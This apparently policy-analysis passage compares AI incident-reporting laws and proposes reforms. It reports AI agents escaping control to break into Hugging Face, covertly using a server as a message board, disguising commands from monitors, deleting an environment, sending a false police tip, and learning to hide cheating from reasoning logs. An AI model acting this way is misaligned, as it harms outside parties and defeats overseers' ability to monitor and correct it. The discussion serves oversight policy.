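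An agent's written reasoning is the most informative record, but it isn't always reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which models' stated reasoning didn't match how they had produced their answers. They also cite research which found that a model penalised for writing about cheating can learn to cheat without writing about it. A developer that trains a model not to write alarming reasoning may therefore see fewer warning signs in its logs but understand the model less well. OpenAI now plans to rely more on monitoring this reasoning, so it has a strong interest in avoiding training that makes the reasoning less reliable.

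The most convincing test is to run the agent again and change one thing. Amazon could give Kiro the same task and permissions in a copy of the environment to see how often it deletes everything. Anthropic could repeat its test with a practice form that loads. Both companies would need the exact version of the model, its settings and the original files.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI similarly built a test of how readily a model attacks the systems around it during ExploitGym. It found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make such attacks more than 100 times rarer. This is good evidence that the set-up of the original tests mattered a great deal, but it doesn't show that the model was free of fault, because the model still chose to attack another company in those tests. METR couldn't test the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after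 the incident. That was a sensible way to contain the model, but no outsider could then check whether the model would have behaved the same way on tasks it could solve.

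## Incident disclosure rules for frontier AI

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly chose for themselves what to publish about their agents' accidents in 2026. Laws in California and the European Union already require them to report some incidents to a government, and a New York law will do the same from January 2027. If a law's definition of an incident depends on who caused the harm, a developer that blames somebody else can conclude it has nothing to report, and the regulator never sees the evidence.

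### What developers have to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses nearly the same definitions but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, both take effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

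The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which sets the deadlines and contents of incident reports. In the United States, the White House demanded in October 2026 that developers disclose incidents, and three federal agencies published guidance the same month, as Hoefer describes.

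| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | White House demand and federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Tampering with or theft of model weights, loss of control, a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer to evade controls | Same | A serious incident; the Code includes serious cybersecurity breaches | Demand: any incident involving a developer's model. Guidance: significant uninstructed actions that compromise an agent's controls |
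| Harm threshold | Death or injury for weights and loss of control; for a catastrophe, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage; for deception, no harm but materially increased catastrophic risk | Same | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | None |
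| Causal test | For a catastrophe, the model "materially" contributed | Same | The model directly or indirectly led to the harm; under the Code, reasonable suspicion is enough | Guidance: an adversary was not the primary cause |
| Testing and internal use | Covered, except deception in a test designed to elicit it | Same | Doubtful for models not yet on the market | Guidance covers training and testing |
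| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | Demand: "immediately" |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services; same for imminent danger | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A process still under design; NIST, the NSA and CISA for the guidance |
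| Records | Unredacted copies of published documents for five years; nothing on incident logs | Same | Incident documentation for five years under the Code | Guidance: preserve evidence and keep tamper-resistant logs |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None stated |

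Both state laws require every frontier developer to report, but only a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined for not reporting. A report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use. The developer doesn't have to identify a cause. It can choose to amend the report if it learns more, whereas carmakers must update some items under NHTSA's crash-reporting order. The EU's Code, by contrast, requires developers to describe the chain of events and analyze the root cause, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed.

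A developer can also bind itself to do more. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. METR explains in an overview of frontier AI regulations that these commitments are legally binding. A developer that promised to rerun its model after every serious incident would have to do so or risk a fine, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the promises vague. New York's law, unlike California's, requires the framework to describe these practices "in detail".

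### When somebody else is to blame

Under either state law, a developer may still have to report an incident caused by a careless user or a hostile outsider. But some of the definitions depend on a person's role.

Suppose a criminal uses an AI agent to steal $2 billion. Under both laws, a cyberattack or theft counts towards a catastrophe only if the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If the criminal approved each step, the developer can argue that a human supervised the model, so there is nothing to report. If he gave one instruction and left the agent to work alone, the developer probably has an incident to report. The difference matters to anyone studying loss of control, but a regulator would want to know about both thefts. The developer also decides which kind of theft occurred, using logs that nobody else has.

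The requirement that the model "materially" contributed gives developers less room to avoid reporting, because several parties can contribute materially to the same harm. In the crash at the red light, late braking may have contributed materially despite the other driver's offence, but an engineer would have to replay the log to find out. A developer that doesn't investigate may honestly believe that its model made no difference. New York tries to limit this problem by starting the reporting period once a developer has learned enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, but a developer that investigates less will also learn fewer of the facts that would support that belief.

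New York's law expressly leaves a developer free to assert that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. This clause is in the provisions on violations, and the reporting duty has no matching exception. The natural reading is that a developer may blame someone else in its report or in court but must still file the report.

The governor's memo approving the law, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), similarly allows a developer's report to describe the limits of what it knows when an unaffiliated third party has modified the model. This is fair, since a developer may know little about what someone did with a downloaded model. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, read the memo as letting companies qualify their liability by separating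 what they controlled from what third parties did. A lawyer could then write the first report the state receives as a defence of the company, as Cruise's staff did when they blamed the hit-and-run driver and left out that their car had dragged the pedestrian. The state would still learn that an incident had happened and could ask about it.

The EU's rules make it hardest for a developer to avoid reporting by blaming a user, because they cover harm that an AI system led to "directly or indirectly". OpenAI blames Raine's death on his misuse of ChatGPT. If a similar death occurred in Europe, that argument wouldn't settle whether the company had to report it, and a signatory of the Code that reasonably suspected a link would have ten days to file a report. In California the same death would probably not qualify, even under today's law, because one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe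 and a chatbot giving a user harmful answers isn't obviously a loss of control.

### The White House demand

According to Hoefer, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, told AI developers in October 2026 to report incidents involving their models immediately and to repair any damage promptly. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

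A task force normally needs a statute, or a regulation made under one, to impose an enforceable duty on private companies. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), a Reuters explainer published three weeks earlier, reports that no federal law generally requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm. Hoefer's account of the demand mentions no penalty and no new legal power. On that evidence, a developer that ignores the demand risks damaging its relations with the government, but not a fine for silence alone. Other federal laws still apply, and the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that misled customers about its safeguards.

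The voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has the lowest harm threshold of these rules, because an agent's unauthorised action can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. But the guidance excludes events caused mainly by an adversary's instructions, so a developer could keep an event out of the "control incident" category by blaming a counterparty for planting the instructions. However, the task force also wants to hear about jailbreaks and hacks.

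State law could make federal guidance binding. California may designate a federal guidance document as an alternative to its own reporting rules if the document's standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses this alternative violates state law if it fails to meet the federal standard. New York has a similar provision. California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a contract that required secrecy could prevent a developer from reporting an incident.

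Congress may set disclosure rules by statute. A House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department would pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders within 48 hours. It would also consult developers when setting the reporting thresholds, so the companies would help decide what they have to report. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would also include reporting of serious incidents, according to RadarFirst, which sells incident-management software.

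### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

California officials said the break-in didn't meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara. The text of SB 53 mostly supports them. OpenAI's agents had escaped the company's control, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An unsupervised cyberattack can count as a catastrophe only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

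Deception was the most arguable ground for reporting, because it requires no injury. METR found that agents had disguised their commands in more than 7 percent of the transcripts it received. The exception for testing doesn't clearly apply, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would deceive it. But the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". All the examples METR found were small and obvious, so an official could reasonably decide that they didn't meet this standard. Another could answer that the clause is meant for agents capable of attacking a company while disguising their commands. The developer makes this judgment first, and if it decides against reporting, the state may never review that decision.

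New York's law would probably have given the same result, because its definitions match, and it wasn't yet in force.

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the break-in. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The closest harm listed in the Act is probably serious harm to property, and the break-in may not qualify because Hugging Face contained it within days. The Code is clearer because it requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, within five days.

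The larger doubt is whether the Act covers the model involved. An internal research model drove most of the attack, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. If a future incident involves only such a model, a developer could argue that the Act doesn't apply, without blaming anybody. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that companies often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products.

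Anthropic's incidents were further below the state thresholds. The incomplete visa applications and the false tip to the Philadelphia police injured nobody. Merken and Scarcella add that some Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Without injuries or enormous losses, those break-ins aren't reportable in California either. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like a control incident under the federal guidance, and Anthropic told the government about them itself. US securities rules require a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident that it judges material to investors. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, but a test agent's break-in at a small firm may not matter much to its investors.

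GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies their agents had breached. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. (One of the contributors has since joined the California office that receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic.) SB 53's threshold is too high for that purpose, because a law that collects evidence only after a billion-dollar loss would have missed the most informative AI incident of 2026.

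### Reporting whatever the cause

Lawmakers could require a report whenever a model carried out, or substantially helped with, a seriously harmful act, regardless of human supervision. The developer would have to report the $2 billion theft even if the criminal had approved each step. This would change how the developer classifies incidents and what it discloses, much as NHTSA's 30-second rule stops a carmaker from leaving out a crash because the driver had just taken over.

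A broad trigger of this kind could backfire in two ways. It could produce many reports that regulators have no use for, such as one for every fraudulent email in which a chatbot corrected the spelling. The duty also depends on the developer finding out what its customers did, so a developer that agrees to keep no customer data, or that releases a model's weights, will discover and report fewer crimes. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) therefore proposes that reporting cover everyone in the chain that supplies and deploys a model. A bank that runs a downloaded model is more likely than the developer to see it fail.

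GovAI recommends extending the duties to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Developers would have to classify and disclose events that they can now treat as ordinary test results. This might have led OpenAI to disclose a warning sign before the break-in. On 27 June, its staff traced an alert to agents that were using a software server as a message board. Under a near-miss duty with New York's 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had to report this by 30 June, 11 days before the break-in began. Under California's 15-day deadline, the report would have been due on 12 July, during the break-in.

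New York might not have acted on a report in time. Its AI oversight office gained its first full-time employee only that September, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). But someone at OpenAI would still have had to describe the message board in writing and get approval to send that description to a government. Deciding whether the event was reportable might also have made OpenAI's leaders ask about the similar warning in May.

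Near-miss reporting can reward a company for detecting less. Suppose two developers each run 100,000 tests, and each developer's agents try to escape 200 times. One checks 90 percent of its tests and reports 180 attempts. The other checks 10 percent and reports 20. Someone who compared only the totals would conclude that the more careful company had nine times as many escape attempts. If both companies also had to report how many tests they checked, readers could see that each found two attempts per 1,000 tests checked. These rates are comparable if the second company chose its sample at random. Uber's managers couldn't have made this kind of comparison for their operators because they kept no record of checks that found no problems.

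Near misses don't all need the same reporting rules. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, set out seven design choices and studied nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. Two of these choices are how much harm must have occurred before an incident is reportable and whether reporting is compulsory. A regulator could require prompt reports when an AI agent gains unauthorized access, accept voluntary reports of lesser events, and ask for quarterly totals of the rest. Large developers in California already have to submit summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, and could include the totals in those summaries.

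### Logs and agents' identities

GovAI also wants the law to specify what data developers must preserve. This would affect the first of the developer's choices, what to record. The state laws barely address that choice. California and New York require a developer to keep unredacted versions of documents it has published, but a developer could delete the transcripts of an incident and still satisfy that requirement.

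A rule that only prohibits deleting logs could make them worse, because a developer that must keep whatever it records for five years has an extra reason not to record it. The rule would also have to list what a log must contain. For an agent, a sensible minimum is the model version, its instructions, the tools and credentials available to it, and the time of each action. METR had to reconstruct those times for the OpenAI agents, and shared credentials made it harder to tell which agent had done what.

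Even if everyone follows the rule, storing customers' conversations for a long time puts their privacy at risk and creates a target for hackers. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by requiring companies to keep full records of tests and of actions on outside systems, but to keep ordinary conversations for less time. That would leave gaps in cases like Raine's, where the conversation is most of the evidence. Requiring companies to keep conversations flagged by their own monitors for longer would fill some of these gaps, but it would also give companies a reason to flag fewer.

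GovAI also recommends making the attribution of agents more reliable. Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it, but connecting them to OpenAI required evidence from both companies. If an agent carried an identifier that other parties could read, they could report incidents directly to the developer or a regulator. The developer would then learn of incidents that its own monitors had missed and would find it harder to avoid classifying them.

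Identifiers would work best for companies that are already fairly responsible. A criminal running an open-weight model can remove the identifier, and an agent trying to hide might do the same. A regulator that relied on identifiers would receive many reports about the developers that used them and few about anyone else, so it might again mistake good detection for bad behaviour.

### Outside investigators

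GovAI would make independent investigation of serious incidents compulsory, which would give developers less choice about whether and how to investigate. An investigator with a legal right to the records could also choose the questions, which METR couldn't do. Its agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the company's safeguards had been adequate.

California's SB 53 gives the state little power to verify incident reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on news stories, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say instead that the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. On incident reports, the law's text supports the critics' view. The Office of Emergency Services must review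 each report, but the law doesn't authorise it to enter a company's offices, demand logs or rerun a model, as Britain's vehicle inspectors will be able to do for crashes.

New York may be able to go further without new legislation. Under Public.Law's copy of *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, the office can write rules that add reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. It could use this power to ask developers for the cause, a list of the available logs and a repair plan. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office opened registration for large developers in November and that the attorney general created a separate unit to enforce the law. Requiring information after an incident would improve safety data more than registration will.

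Compulsory investigations could also make developers' own investigations worse. If staff expect an outsider to read everything they write, a company's lawyers may tell them to write nothing until the outsider arrives, as lawyers do after data breaches. Few people have the skills to investigate these incidents, and three researchers needed an AI model's help to get through the material from one. Matias and Zhang warn that some models have an incentive to mislead investigators and that scientists lack reliable ways to prevent it. So compulsory investigations should cover only a few of the worst incidents and near misses each year, plus some chosen at random from the rest. Random selection would give developers a reason to keep good records of events they expect to be minor.

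Under GovAI's proposal, developers would also have to plan fixes for failures, regulators would check that they carry out the plans, and the lessons would be shared across the industry. This is the only one of these reforms that directly affects repairs. But the company would decide what to promise and, like the lawyers in the data-breach study, would have a reason to leave out fixes it might not make and submit a short plan of easy ones. The regulator would therefore need the investigator's list of fixes as well as the company's plan.

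### Safe harbours and extra damages

California and New York both exempt incident reports from public-records requests. This keeps the reports from journalists and competitors, but California can share them with other agencies and New York can send them to its attorney general. Neither law prevents a plaintiff from demanding the company's own copy in a lawsuit. New York's Act does stop private citizens from suing, but only over violations of the Act itself. Hoefer shares Ramakrishnan's worry that a candid report could be as useful to a plaintiff as to an engineer.

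GovAI recommends testing safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. These protections would mostly affect disclosure, and might make staff more willing to classify an awkward event as an incident. One version would protect developers from regulators' fines for near misses they report promptly, while leaving victims free to sue and to obtain the underlying logs. NASA's scheme for pilots similarly excludes accidents and crimes.

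If prompt reporting earns a company immunity, it could report every event within hours and never fix the cause. The immunity should therefore end if the company doesn't carry out its repair plan, and it should not cover failures the company has reported before. A pilot scheme would show whether reports increase, but developers might volunteer only the incidents they want protected, so the extra reports could be the least informative.

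Legal protection for a developer doesn't extend to its employees, who may know things that aren't in any log. Under SB 53, a developer may not punish employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for disclosing certain dangers or violations. If such an employee sues and shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. But the law only covers disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not to outside evaluators such as METR. An engineer who talks to an outside evaluator without permission would need protection from another law.

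Courts could instead encourage investigation by awarding extra damages against a developer that caused harm and had failed to look into a known danger. In the earlier calculation about usage records, a company expected to pay 0.9 percent of the harm if it kept records and 0.6 percent if it did not. If courts always imposed the extra damages, an addition of just over 50 percent would make the records worth keeping. If courts recognised the failure in only one case in four, the addition would have to exceed 200 percent, bringing total damages to more than triple the usual amount.

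Extra damages would push developers to record and investigate, but perhaps too much or in the wrong way. A jury that knows how an accident happened may think the missing test was obvious, and in Shavell's comparison, judging by hindsight leads to too much testing. Companies might also commission investigations mainly to show a jury. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts or legislatures can adequately solve the problem by changing liability rules. He wants government institutions or credibly neutral experts to ensure, before any harm occurs, that developers are investigating their risks properly. Extra damages would still apply to developers and harms that such a regulator had overlooked.

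### The case for narrow duties

A regulator can learn less from 10,000 reports than from 50. More than 7 percent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR received contained a disguised command. If a rule had treated each of those transcripts as a separate near miss, one sample of one set of tests would have produced at least 91 reports, and someone would have had to read them all to find out whether any mattered. Volume is therefore a good objection to near-miss duties without a threshold, but a poor one to the laws already adopted, which seem likely to produce very few reports.

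The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, calls for "timely notification of actionable information to the right sets of actors" in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). A confidential report to a state office does little to help an engineer at another company who needs to block an attack today. A good rule would leave room for both government reports and sharing between companies, since the public has no way to learn what companies leave out of a channel they run for one another.

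The security argument for confidentiality is harder to dismiss, because anyone who steals a detailed report of how an agent escaped can exploit the same weakness until the developer repairs it. California's legislators gave this as a reason for keeping reports confidential. But an anonymous, aggregated annual public summary won't teach other developers much, because so few companies build these models that any entry detailed enough to be useful would let readers guess which company it describes. Staged disclosure would be better. The regulator would get a full account at once, other developers would get the technical lessons after a repair, and the public would get an account later. Narayan proposes sharing New York's confidential reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use, which would help those states but also give more people access to the reports.

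Trade secrets justify removing particular details, such as how a model was trained, but not the fact that an agent used a stolen password. A company that makes that decision for itself can remove too much, as Tesla's redacted crash narratives show. Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a published document must describe what it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. Lawmakers could apply the same rule to public accounts of incidents.

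Small developers have the strongest complaint about cost, because a company with 20 employees has no spare lawyer to sort events under several legal definitions. The states fine only large developers, which keeps costs low for start-ups but exempts small companies whose models can be dangerous. SB 53's findings state that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future. Matias and Zhang add that thresholds based on computing power miss agents and increasingly efficient models. They would judge risk by how autonomous a system is, where it is deployed and what tools it can use, and they want infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper.

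Overlapping laws raise compliance costs without producing more information. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, says New York's separate standard is in tension with the Trump administration's push for a single federal law. One reporting form accepted by every state would remove much of the burden. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank's comparison of the three state laws, describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This supports keeping technical requirements in regulations that an agency can update, but it doesn't justify a threshold of 50 casualties.

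### What carries over from cars

NHTSA's best idea was to base the duty to report on whether the system had been running, which a company can establish in days, and to leave fault for later. A similar test for agents is whether the model had access to the affected system and took an action there. The order's duty to update a report would also work well for AI incidents, because early accounts are often wrong. OpenAI learned much of what it knows about the break-in weeks after first announcing its role.

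The 30-second window is too short for incidents involving AI agents. It suits crashes in which a driver takes control moments beforehand, but the agents' unauthorised message boards first appeared in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. A window of seconds or even days would have excluded them. The log has to cover an agent's messages, files and credentials for as long as other agents can use them.

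Comparing companies' safety records will also be harder. Crash researchers can divide crashes by miles driven and compare the rate with that of human drivers, using independent police reports. AI developers have no agreed equivalent of a mile, since a thousand short chats and one agent that works for a week expose people to very different risks. There is also no comparable independent record of how often human employees take unauthorised actions. For now, incident reports will be more useful for finding particular faults than for ranking companies.

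The people an AI agent deals with are also less dependable witnesses than those in car crashes. The driver of a dented car knows that something hit it and can usually identify the other vehicle, whereas the officials who received the false tip and the visa applications had little reason to suspect a language model. A regulator can check a company's crash reports against complaints and news stories, but for AI agents it will more often need to inspect the developer's logs.
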